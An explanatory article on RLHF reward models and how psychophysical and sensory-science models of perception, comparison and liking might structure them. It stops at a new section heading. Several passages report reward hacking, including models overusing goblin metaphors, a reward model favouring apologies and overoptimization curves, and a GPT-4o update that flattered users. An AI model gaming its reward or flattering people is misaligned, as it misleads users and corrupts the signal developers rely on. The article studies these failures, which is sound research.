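# Structured perceptual models of human preference as an alternative to black-box reward models

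## What is a reward model, and where could perceptual structure go in it?

A reward model is a function that takes an output of an AI system, such as a written answer or an image, and returns a single number that predicts how much people will prefer that output to the alternatives. Developers then train the system to produce outputs that score well. This practice became widespread with chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most reward models are large neural networks that developers fit to people's choices, with few assumptions about how people perceive outputs, come to like them or choose between them.

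Psychologists and food scientists have studied those things for a long time. Psychophysics measures how physical stimuli turn into sensations, and sensory science studies how people perceive and rate the products they eat, drink or use. Both fields have compact models of human judgement, some with only two or three adjustable numbers, and experimenters have checked many of them on people. A reward model with that knowledge built in might predict preferences better in situations nobody has tested, be harder for a system in training to exploit, or both.

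### From comparisons to a score

Developers collect preferences because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the online RLHF Book. The book describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, developers now also use rewards that a program can verify, but they still rely on preference training for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

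The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 under which the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference of their scores. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person picks A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

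Training adjusts the network to lower its average loss over the choices people made. For each pair, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picked A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If they picked B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Unexpected choices affect the scores more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is larger (in this pair, its magnitude is 0.73 if the person picked B and 0.27 if they picked A).

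The Bradley-Terry model does not specify where the scores come from. In the standard design, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. This layer computes a weighted sum of features that the network formed while learning to predict text, and nobody selected them for their bearing on human judgement. The usual reward model is a black box in the sense that it is a general-purpose learned model with little built-in knowledge of how people perceive or choose. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, argue that this design is risky because the reward model can inherit and amplify whatever the language model already encodes, including an answer's length or flattering tone.

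### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a reward model's score without raising what people value, or while lowering it. In one harmless case, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards used goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, that reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. A word that sometimes accompanied playfulness had come to earn reward in its own right. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to answers outside it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports another example, a 2026 case study in which a reward model gave high scores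 to apologies.

The first careful measurement of the effect came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the "gold" model) play the part of people, and trained smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. Then they optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score. It rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy's own score kept climbing. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For that method the gold score followed

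R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far the outputs have moved from where they started (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

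Later researchers have mostly found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) offers a partial remedy, combining several reward models so that a quirk in any one of them has less effect.

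The newest result concerns how much protection more data provides. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the starting system. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A √log M curve fit the results with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, though log M fit about as well in some runs. This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only about 1.4.

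That derivation assumes that each response has its own reward, independent of all the others, so comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. A reward model with a built-in theory of perception instead assumes that rewards are related. For example, it might predict how much people will like an untasted drink from its sweetness, using a curve that other experiments have already established. This added structure may not help, because the networks in the experiments could also generalise from one response to another, and their gains still followed the slow curve.

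### Three places for structure

Before a preference is recorded, a person encounters a stimulus, has a sensation, likes it to some degree, and gives an answer. Theory can help model each of these steps, as the example of a guest with a cup of tea shows.

At the sensation stage, the physical stimulus becomes something the guest perceives. The first spoonful of sugar changes the taste of the tea a great deal, while the sixth is hard to notice. A structured model would use a fixed type of curve to map the amount of sugar to perceived sweetness, with one or two numbers to fit.

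The liking stage maps sweetness to enjoyment. The guest likes the tea better with one spoonful than with none, better still with two, and less with four. The best-liked combination of attributes is the guest's ideal point, and liking falls with distance from it. A flexible network that has only seen cups with zero, one or two spoonfuls may extend the upward trend. Gao and colleagues describe the same error with text, where a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better may learn to favor length without limit. In a model with an ideal point, liking always falls past the peak. Locating the peak still requires data, and cups from the rising side alone give a poor estimate of where it is.

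The next stage is the answer stage, where liking turns into a choice, a rating or a remark. A guest who finds the tea sickly may tell the host it is lovely. If the host asks for marks out of nine, one guest's seven may mean the same as another's five. The Bradley-Terry model is a simple theory of this stage, as is Thurstone's older model, in which each item evokes a noisy sensation and the larger one wins. So even the standard reward model has a little structure, which accounts for random slips that become rarer as the gap in scores widens. It does not account for politeness, so if every guest praises sweet tea to be polite, the fitted score for sweet tea goes up.

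The score is r(x) = g(f(x)), where f maps the stimulus x to a sensation and g maps the sensation to liking. A third function, h, turns two scores into the probability of a recorded choice. The usual reward model learns f and g together as a single network and uses the Bradley-Terry model for h. In a structured model, a theory of perception, liking or choice fixes part of the form of f, g or h, leaving few free parameters. A hybrid model combines a structured model with a learned part, such as a network that corrects its errors.

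Built-in structure deserves extra trust only if it is validated, meaning that its form has already held up in other experiments with people. Much of it is not. For example, Yang and colleagues split a reward model's internal representation into one part that can affect the score and another meant to absorb irrelevant attributes such as length. They report better accuracy and better results after training, on both mathematics and dialogue. But they based the split on a general argument about causes, and the network learns what goes into each part, so no experiment on human judgement determined its form.

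The sensation stage also suits materials with measurable physical properties, such as the concentration of sugar or the pressure of sound, better than it suits text. Apart from length, a paragraph has few physically measurable properties that are relevant to whether it answers the question, so the liking and answer stages look like the more natural places to start for text.

Fixing part of the form can make exploitation harder or easier, depending on whether the theory is right. If f assigns the same sensation to two images, an optimiser can't gain anything by swapping one for the other. This is welcome if people can't tell the images apart either, but if they can, a system in training can spoil the aspect that differs without lowering its score. A model with very few parameters is bound to leave some features out, and Gao and colleagues point to theoretical work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell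 in which a proxy that omits relevant features leads, under certain conditions, to unlimited loss.

### Two tests

Two tests show whether a reward model is good. The prediction test measures how well the model predicts people's preferences on new cases, often by accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks in the right order. A harder version tests transfer, using new cases from a different setting. The optimisation test checks whether people still approve of a system's outputs after the system has trained against the model.

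An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that a reward model can rank most pairs of outputs correctly and still make a system worse when the system is optimised against it. The system produces three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true acceptability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes acceptability with a spurious score that favours the rare third output, so that output gets the highest reward, while the other two are ranked in the right order. If two different outputs are drawn from the system at random, the reward model ranks them correctly about 92% of the time. Under strong optimisation, however, the system shifts towards always producing the third output, and average acceptability falls from about 0.74 towards 0.4.

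The prediction test averages over cases that arise without optimisation, but optimisation favours cases where the score is too high. Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways this goes wrong, two of which matter most for the shape of their curves. If the model's errors are just well-behaved random noise, selecting for a high score partly selects for lucky errors, so true reward rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall. When the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, each extra point of score brings 0.8 of a point of real improvement. They attribute the downturn mainly to optimised outputs drifting away from the training data, to where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds.

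Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on fresh examples of the same task, whereas in over-optimisation the score does improve but was never quite the right thing to measure. The distinction is not sharp, since a model that stayed correct on every output an optimiser could reach would pass both the prediction test and the optimisation test. But no test set covers all of those outputs, so doing well on the prediction test is weak evidence that a model will pass the optimisation test.

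Experiments with language models support this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the system trained on it, and finds that models of similar accuracy can lead to different results. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified a cause unrelated to hacking. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly equal scores to the outputs a system is likely to produce, so training gets almost no signal. They proved that the minimum training time grows as the variance of those scores shrinks, and that a system can therefore learn faster from a much less accurate reward model. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. A structured model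 could have the same problem if its sensation curve is nearly flat where the system's outputs lie.

It is hard to decide what should count as approval in the optimisation test. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) suggests that the click-based reward helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The live trial relied partly on the same kind of clicks, so it was poorly suited to catching the problem.

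## How does psychophysics model sensation and comparison?

Psychophysics is most useful for modeling f, the step from stimulus to sensation, and h, the step from two sensations to an answer. The first experimenters could not measure sensations directly, so they counted how often a person could tell two stimuli apart.

### The smallest difference people notice

In the first half of the nineteenth century the German physiologist Ernst Weber had people compare pairs of weights and pairs of lines. Psychologists call the smallest change a person can detect the just-noticeable difference. Weber found that it grows in proportion to the stimulus:

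ΔI = kI

Here, *I* is the intensity, Δ*I* is the just-noticeable difference, and *k* is a constant called the Weber fraction. In an example from *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021), a person lifting 5 kg just notices an extra 0.1 kg, so *k* is 0.02. The same person lifting 10 kg would need an extra 0.2 kg to notice a difference.

There is no sharp boundary between differences people notice and differences they miss. When someone compares two nearly equal weights many times, they pick the heavier one slightly more than half the time, and the proportion climbs smoothly as the gap widens. The experimenter picks a point on that curve, such as 75%, and calls the gap there just noticeable. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, stress that this choice is a convention. A point closer to 50% gives a smaller just noticeable gap, and so a smaller Weber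 fraction k, for the same person and weights. Weber's law is the claim that, once the point is fixed, k stays constant across intensities.

Weber's law holds roughly, over a middle range of magnitudes. In dim light, the just-noticeable difference in brightness is closer to proportional to the square root of the background brightness than to the background brightness itself. The meta-analysis *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes* found that animals fit the law approximately on average, but that single datasets often departed from it in either direction. In a few, discrimination got easier at higher magnitudes.

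### Fechner's logarithm

Weber's law is about telling things apart, and it leaves open how strong anything feels. Gustav Fechner tried to get from one to the other. Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), assumed that a small step in sensation, dS, is proportional to the relative step in the stimulus, dI/I. Adding up the steps from the threshold I₀, where sensation begins, gives

S = K log(I / I₀)

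Fechner illustrated this with a table of logarithms. Going from 10 to 11 raises the logarithm by 0.0414, and so does going from 100 to 110. But adding 10 raises the logarithm by 0.301 when the starting number is 10 and by only 0.0043 when it is 1,000. Below the threshold the formula gives negative values, which Fechner took to represent unconscious sensations.

Critics have long objected that Fechner had no right to treat every just-noticeable difference as an equal amount of sensation. Dzhafarov and Colonius reply that Fechner's derivations do not use just-noticeable differences at all. One of them needs two premises. The felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio, and felt differences add up, so that the difference from a to c is the difference from a to b plus the difference from b to c. If F gives the felt difference for each ratio, then

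F(b/a) + F(c/b) = F(c/a)

If equal ratios between stimuli produce equal felt differences, then sensation must grow with the logarithm of the stimulus, because the logarithm is the only well-behaved function that turns multiplication into addition. But the premise is an assumption about sensation, and it could be false even if Weber's law were exactly true.

If each small relative step in the stimulus adds a fixed percentage to the sensation instead of a fixed amount, sensation grows as a power of the intensity. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* builds on a general form of this idea, with extra constants that matter near the threshold. The theory accounts for loudness when one sound masks another and for loudness in cochlear implant users. The paper concludes that, in hearing, Weber's law needs replacing but Fechner's plan of building a scale out of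 just-noticeable differences still works.

### Stevens's power law

S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, preferred to ask people directly. In magnitude estimation, observers give each stimulus a number in proportion to how strong it seems. For brightness, loudness, heaviness and similar qualities, Stevens (1958), in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, reported that equal ratios of stimulus produce equal ratios of sensation, which implies

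S = cI^α

with an exponent α for each quality and a constant c that depends on the units. On logarithmic axes the ratings should fall on a straight line with slope α. The table gives exponents from Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents*, except for electric shock, which comes from Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*.

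| What people rated | Exponent | Doubling the stimulus multiplies the rating by |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a target in the dark | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| Loudness, by sound pressure | 0.67 | 1.59 |
| Sweetness of saccharin | 0.8 | 1.74 |
| Length of a line | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Sweetness of sucrose | 1.3 | 2.46 |
| Electric shock to the fingertips | 3.5 | 11.3 |

On Fechner's curve, each further spoonful of sugar in the cup of tea adds less sweetness than the one before. With the exponent of 1.3 for sucrose, each spoonful adds more, and the sixth adds about 2.2 times as much rated sweetness as the first. A developer who wanted to build a sweetness curve into a reward model would therefore have to decide whether it should flatten or steepen, and would need a separate curve for saccharin.

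Psychologists have long argued about whether power-law exponents describe sensation or the method of measuring it. Some exponents are quite stable while the method stays the same. Gottesman, Rubin and Legge (1981), in *A Power Law for Perceived Contrast in Human Vision*, used magnitude estimation on striped patterns and found exponents near 0.7 for both dim and bright patterns and both coarse and fine stripes. Exponents vary more when the task changes. They tend to be higher when observers adjust a stimulus to match a given number than when they assign the numbers themselves, and higher when the experimenter uses a narrow range of stimuli. When observers pick a stimulus halfway between two others, or sort stimuli into evenly spaced categories, the results are closer to Fechner's logarithmic law. Some critics dismissed magnitude estimation, concluding that it measures how people use numbers.

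Zhou and colleagues offer a way for both curves to be right. In their account a stimulus s evokes a noisy internal response with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s). Ratings reflect the mean. The ability to notice a small change depends on how fast the mean moves compared with the noise:

sensitivity = |μ′(s)| / σ(s)

Under Weber's law, sensitivity is proportional to 1/s. If the mean follows a power law, s^α, its slope is proportional to s^(α−1), so the noise must also grow as s^α, whatever the value of α. The sixth spoonful of sugar can therefore add more rated sweetness than the first and still be harder to notice, because the noise has grown too.

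Older work by Green and Luce provides some support. They had observers rate the loudness of a tone and found that the spread of the ratings was a nearly constant fraction of their mean. Zhou and colleagues also tested a more general version, meant to cover the low intensities where both laws fail, on sweetness, saltiness, contrast and two kinds of sound. It matched average ratings well in all five cases, and simpler assumptions about noise often did worse. But for each quality they fitted three parameters to the sensitivity data and then three more to the ratings, so the match is weaker evidence than if they had predicted the ratings without fitting them.

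Their analysis implies that data on what people can tell apart cannot determine f without some further measurement or assumption about noise, which makes it hard to fix f in advance. A logarithmic response with constant noise obeys Weber's law, but so does a linear response whose noise grows in proportion to the response. Validating a curve on ratings also doesn't validate it for comparisons, which most reward models learn from.

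### Thurstone's noisy comparisons

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone began with the fact that people give different answers about the same pair of items on different occasions. He inferred that the sensation an item evokes fluctuates around a typical value, and he used this fluctuation as the unit of measurement.

In Case V, the simplest of his five versions, A evokes a sensation drawn from a normal distribution with mean s_A and standard deviation σ. B does the same around s_B, with the same σ. If the two fluctuations are independent, their variances add, so the difference between the sensations has mean s_A − s_B and variance 2σ². Its standard deviation is σ√2. The person prefers A whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

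P(A over B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If 76% of choices go to A, the gap between the items is 0.706 × √2, or about 1.0σ, because Φ(0.706) is 0.76. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same 76% gives a gap of log(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15 in log-odds. These gaps are in different units, so a fair comparison scales both by the same factor.

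| Size of the gap | Thurstone, Case V | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.638 | 0.640 |
| The original gap | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Twice | 0.921 | 0.909 |
| Four times | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The two models are almost impossible to tell apart when the choice is close to even. Even at twice the gap, a thousand comparisons of one pair would separate them by only about 1.4 standard errors. At four times the gap, Thurstone's model predicts an upset about once in 420 comparisons and Bradley-Terry about once in 100. The difference matters a little in training, because a rater's mistaken click on such a lopsided pair pulls on the fitted gap nearly twice as hard under Thurstone's model as under Bradley-Terry.

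Replacing the normal noise in Thurstone's derivation with noise from a Gumbel distribution, a slightly skewed bell curve, gives the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. He assumed that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on the other options. That assumption tends to fail when options are similar. For example, a second, nearly identical pot of green tea should take customers mainly from the first pot and hardly any from the coffee, but Luce's assumption implies that it takes the same proportion from each.

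So today's reward models already use a choice rule from this family, and swapping Bradley-Terry for Case V would probably change little. The open question is what further structure adds. Thurstone's own paper contains one candidate, because he thought Case V suitable only for "rather coarse scaling". His full law is

s_A − s_B = z √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

Here z is the point on the bell curve that matches the observed proportion, each item has its own noise, and ρ is the correlation between the two items' noise. In Thurstone's example, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both handwriting samples. If this raises ρ to 0.5 and both items are equally noisy, a 76% preference implies a gap of 0.71σ, compared with 1.0σ when ρ is 0.

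Unequal noise can distort a scale more seriously. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, A, B and C, each with one and a half times the noise of the one before. B beats A in 71% of comparisons and C beats B in 71%, but the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. A reward model that assumes equal noise would treat the two gaps as equal. If people judge factual answers consistently and poems erratically, such a model will understate differences between poems relative to differences between factual answers, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't fix that. Stevens also objected that the usual assumptions about noise are often wrong for quantities like loudness.

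In principle, experimenters can catch some of these errors. Thurstone pointed out in *The Measurement of Value* that the law allows checks of internal consistency without any physical measurement of the items. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, Case V predicts that A beats C 92% of the time. A result of 80% would mean that something in the model is wrong, perhaps because people judged the pairs on different attributes. The law can also be applied to things that have no physical units. Thurstone moved from weights and grey papers to preferences among nationalities, in what *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* calls "a rather severe test" of the law. Researchers on image quality now often use Case V, although, according to *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo*, some gave it up because its error bars were hard to find.

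### Response bias and response time

Two later theories add structure at the answer stage. Signal detection theory, from the 1950s, separates how well people can tell things apart from how willing they are to say yes. An observer listening for a faint tone has a noisy internal response and says yes when it passes a cutoff, called the criterion. The measure of sensitivity is

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean responses with and without the tone. The criterion can move while d′ stays put.

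The same arithmetic applies to thumbs-up buttons. Suppose one group of users approves 84% of good answers and 16% of poor ones, while a more generous group approves 98% and 50%. Both groups have a d′ of about 2, so they distinguish good from poor equally well and differ only in their criterion. A reward model fitted to raw approval rates would give higher scores to answers rated by the second group, even if they were no better. Asking people to choose between two answers removes the yes-or-no cutoff, and signal detection theory then reduces to Case V, where a d′ of 1 again gives a 76% preference. Signal detection theory is harder to apply to ratings than to tones because an experimenter knows whether a tone was played, but nobody has an independent record of whether most answers were good.

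The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced to psychology in 1978, describes how a choice unfolds over time. Evidence starts at zero and wanders randomly, with an average speed v towards the better option. When it reaches +a the person chooses A, and when it reaches −a the person chooses B. With the random part scaled to a variance of 1 per unit of time,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

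mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

If v is proportional to the difference in scores, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry model again. The second formula adds the average decision time, which Bradley-Terry doesn't predict. With a threshold of 1, a 76% preference requires a speed of 0.58 and takes 0.90 units of time on average, while a 99% preference requires a speed of 2.3 and takes 0.43.

From choices alone, we can estimate only the product av of the threshold a and the speed v. A cautious person with a threshold of 4 and a speed of 0.58 chooses A 99% of the time, as does a hasty person with a threshold of 1 and a speed of 2.3, even though the cautious person's preference is much weaker. Their decision times differ by a factor of 16, so we can tell a strong preference from a careful decision by also measuring how long each person takes.

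This simple version predicts that mistaken choices take as long as correct ones, but experiments often find otherwise. Ratcliff's fuller model therefore lets the speed at which evidence accumulates vary between trials. Recorded times also include steps other than deciding, such as seeing the options and pressing a key. Psychologists usually treat the time these steps take as roughly constant. This is reasonable for a flash of light, but someone comparing two long written answers spends most of the time reading, and longer answers take longer to read.

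## What shape does liking take?

The function g turns the sensation a stimulus produces into liking. For many attributes, liking rises with intensity and then falls. *Relationships between Intensity and Liking for Chemosensory Stimuli in Food Models* (Endrizzi, Cliceri and colleagues, 2021) traces the first reports of this inverted U to Joseph Priestley in 1775 and Wilhelm Wundt in 1874.

Liking can peak when an attribute's benefit runs out but its drawback keeps growing. When Endrizzi and colleagues added sugar to a chocolate pudding, its average bitterness fell from 30.9 to 6.9 on a 100-point scale. After that, little bitterness is left to remove, but more sugar can still make the pudding sickly.

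### The ideal-point model

The usual formula for a peak of this kind is

liking = c − Σ w(x − z)²

Here x is the amount of an attribute, z is the person's ideal amount, w sets how fast liking falls with distance from the ideal, and c is the liking for a product that is ideal on every attribute. The sum runs over the attributes, each with its own x, z and w.

Suppose the guest with the cup of tea has c = 8, w = 0.5 and an ideal of two spoonfuls of sugar. Predicted liking is 6 with no sugar, 7.5 with one spoonful, 8 with two, 6 with four and 0 with six. The formula is symmetrical, so two spoonfuls too few lower predicted liking as much as two too many. People's actual liking may not be symmetrical, and whether it is can depend on the units. If perceived sweetness is a curved function of sugar, liking can't be symmetrical in both sugar and sweetness.

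"More is better" is a limiting case of the same formula. Multiplying out one term gives

−w(x − z)² = −wx² + 2wzx − wz²

The last part is the same for every product, so c can absorb it. Now move z further and further away, shrinking w so that 2wz stays equal to a fixed slope b. What remains is

bx − (b/2z)x²

and the second part vanishes as z grows. With b = 1, five spoonfuls score 3.75 if the ideal is ten spoonfuls and 4.99 if it is a thousand. A straight line gives 5.

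Psychologists call the straight-line version the vector model because each person has a preferred direction rather than a preferred point. According to *Subjective (dis)utility of effort*, if the vector model fits someone well, their favourite lies outside the set of items tested. A system trained against such a model will therefore push the attribute as far as it can.

With several attributes, even very distant ideal points often imply a different order of preference from the matching vectors, as Van Deun, Groenen and Delbeke (2005) found in *VIPSCAL*. For example, suppose drink B is 0.1 units sweeter than drink A but 3 units more sour, and a person's ideal is far sweeter than both and exactly as sour as A. The vector model predicts that the person prefers B. With equal weights on the two attributes, the ideal-point model predicts A unless the ideal is more than about 45 units sweeter than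 A.

### Coombs's unfolding

The psychologist Clyde Coombs devised a way to find ideal points from rankings alone, which avoids the question of how evenly people use a rating scale. Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues (2004), in *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements*, describe the version with one attribute. The products and each person's ideal point lie on a single line, the joint scale, and people rank the products by distance from their ideal point. If the line were a strip of paper folded at a person's ideal point, the ranking would be the order of the products going outwards from the fold. Coombs worked backwards, unfolding many people's rankings into the one line that could have produced them.

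If three teas have one, two and four spoonfuls of sugar, the halfway points between each pair are at 1.5, 2.5 and 3 spoonfuls. A person's ranking of the teas changes only when their ideal point crosses one of these.

| Ideal point (spoonfuls) | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 2, 1, 4 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2, 4, 1 |
| Above 3 | 4, 2, 1 |

Three teas have six possible orders, and the single-attribute model rules out the two that rank the middle tea last. With m products it allows only m(m − 1)/2 + 1 rankings, which is 11 of 120 for five products and 46 of about 3.6 million for ten. Data can therefore contradict the model, and real data generally do contradict its strict form. Kamiya and colleagues note that a single attribute can hardly ever explain every ranking, which is why later researchers added random error. Adding attributes also helps, but the model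 then rules out fewer rankings, and once there are m − 1 attributes it rules out none.

The last row of the table matters most for optimisation. A person whose ideal is 3.5 spoonfuls and a person whose ideal is 30 rank the three teas identically, so no number of these rankings could distinguish them, although one of them would hate a cup with ten spoonfuls.

Two or more attributes can in principle solve this. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*, study external unfolding, where the products' positions are already known and only the person's ideal point is missing. Each comparison places the ideal point on one side of the boundary halfway between two products, and boundaries running in many directions narrow down where it can be. They prove that if the products fill any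 patch of the map, however small, the complete ranking determines the ideal point, even when it lies outside the patch. The proof locates the ideal point where lines from two places cross, so it needs at least two attributes. It also assumes that choices contain no errors and that preference follows distance exactly, which are demanding assumptions for an ideal point far from anything people have tasted.

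Internal unfolding is harder because it has to infer the positions of both the people and the products from the rankings. Hettmansperger and Thomas (2025), in *Estimation of J Scales for Unidimensional Unfolding*, point out that one person's ranking is compatible with more than one joint scale. Van Deun and colleagues report that with real data the method usually produces maps that fit well but are meaningless, for instance with all the people bunched in the centre of a ring of products. They tried to fix this with a program that could represent some people by ideal points and others by vectors. On 39 staff members' rankings of ten psychology journals, the program still produced a meaningless map until they added further restrictions.

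### Preference mapping

Food companies use the same geometry to design products. In external preference mapping, a trained panel describes the products, consumers rate how much they like them, and a statistical model links the ratings to the descriptions. Internal preference mapping builds a map from the consumers' ratings and adds the sensory descriptions afterwards. PAL, a recent approach to reward modelling, applies ideal points to the outputs of AI systems.

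*Validation of Optimization Methods for Sensory Characteristics* (Jeong, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) applies external mapping to apple juice. Eight panellists trained for 16 hours over three months, then scored seven commercial juices on 12 attributes such as sourness, turbidity and honey flavour. The researchers condensed those scores into a map on which similar juices lie close together. Next, 160 consumers rated how much they liked each juice, and the researchers fitted a curved surface of predicted liking over the map for each consumer. They marked the region where that person's predicted liking was above average, overlaid all the regions, and took the spot where most of them overlapped as the ideal juice. They made this juice by blending three existing juices that surround the spot on the map.

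The team also repeated the procedure using descriptions from untrained consumers instead of the panel, with two different questionnaires. Eighty new consumers then tasted the three resulting blends and showed no significant preference among them. This is good evidence that untrained consumers' descriptions can replace the panel's, but weaker evidence for the curved surface, because a blend of three juices lies between them on the map and the team didn't have to extrapolate.

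The surfaces are fitted to little data. A full quadratic surface over a two-dimensional map has six coefficients, and each consumer supplied seven ratings. *Liking Product Landscape* reports that analysts seldom use elliptical and quadratic models.

### People who like sugar and people who don't

Sugar water is probably the best place to look at individual curves, since it involves one ingredient and hardly any flavour besides sweetness. In *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards*, Davidovich, Shestakova and colleagues (2026) had 100 people taste five strengths of sucrose solution, from 0.05 to 0.83 moles per litre (M), or about 17 to 284 grams per litre. Each person tasted every strength five times and rated it from −100 to +100. The researchers called people "sweet-likers" if they rated the strongest solution highest, and "sweet-dislikers"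 otherwise. The bottom row of the table is the average over all 100 people, weighted by group size.

| Mean liking | 0.05 M | 0.10 M | 0.21 M | 0.42 M | 0.83 M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikers (72 people) | 8.28 | 9.36 | 15.28 | 6.69 | −16.42 |
| Likers (28 people) | −7.64 | −5.93 | 12 | 31.07 | 51.07 |
| Everyone | 3.8 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 13.5 | 2.5 |

The pooled curve, which peaks in the middle and never drops below zero, describes neither group. The dislikers clearly dislike the strongest solution, while the likers enjoy each stronger solution more than the one before. If everyone had to be served the same drink, the best choice would be 0.21 M, with an average liking of 14.4. Serving each group its favourite raises the average to 25.3.

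The ideal-point formula shows how pooling goes wrong in general. If everyone has the same c and w but a different ideal, then

average liking = c − w(x − z̄)² − w Var(z)

where z̄ is the average ideal and Var(z) is the variance of people's ideals. The pooled curve peaks at z̄ even if nobody's ideal is there. If half of the host's guests want one spoonful of sugar and half want five, average liking peaks at three. A reward model that gives everyone the same score has this problem however well it fits the average.

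Part of the gap between the likers and the dislikers arises because Davidovich and colleagues defined the groups by how people rated the strongest solution. Random ratings would still have given the "likers" a high average at 0.83 M and lower ones elsewhere, but they would not have produced a steady climb across the four weaker solutions. The two groups also gave similar ratings of how sweet each solution was (161.75 and 159.07 out of 200 for the strongest), so the difference appears to lie in g, not f. An earlier experiment with 49 people gave the same pattern, except that the dislikers' average peaked at 0.10 M.

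Iatridi, Hayes and Yeomans (2019), in *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*, avoided that rule. They had 148 adults rate plain water and seven strengths of sucrose, up to 1 M, and used an algorithm to group them by the whole shape of their curves. In the three main groups, liking rose with strength (31.5% of people), fell (18.5%), or peaked at a moderate strength, typically 0.25 M (50%). When they applied the top-strength rule to the same people, it labelled 113 of them dislikers. Only 27 of those had falling curves, while 64 had a peak in the middle and 22 liked strong solutions but preferred one slightly weaker than the strongest. So the 72 dislikers in the 2026 experiment are probably a mixture too, and their average curve may not describe many of them individually.

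*Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle* (Iatridi, Armitage and colleagues, 2020) found the same three shapes among 126 Americans. This time the middle group's peak was at 0.5 M, so the shape was more consistent between the two countries than the location of the peak.

### Extrapolating past the data

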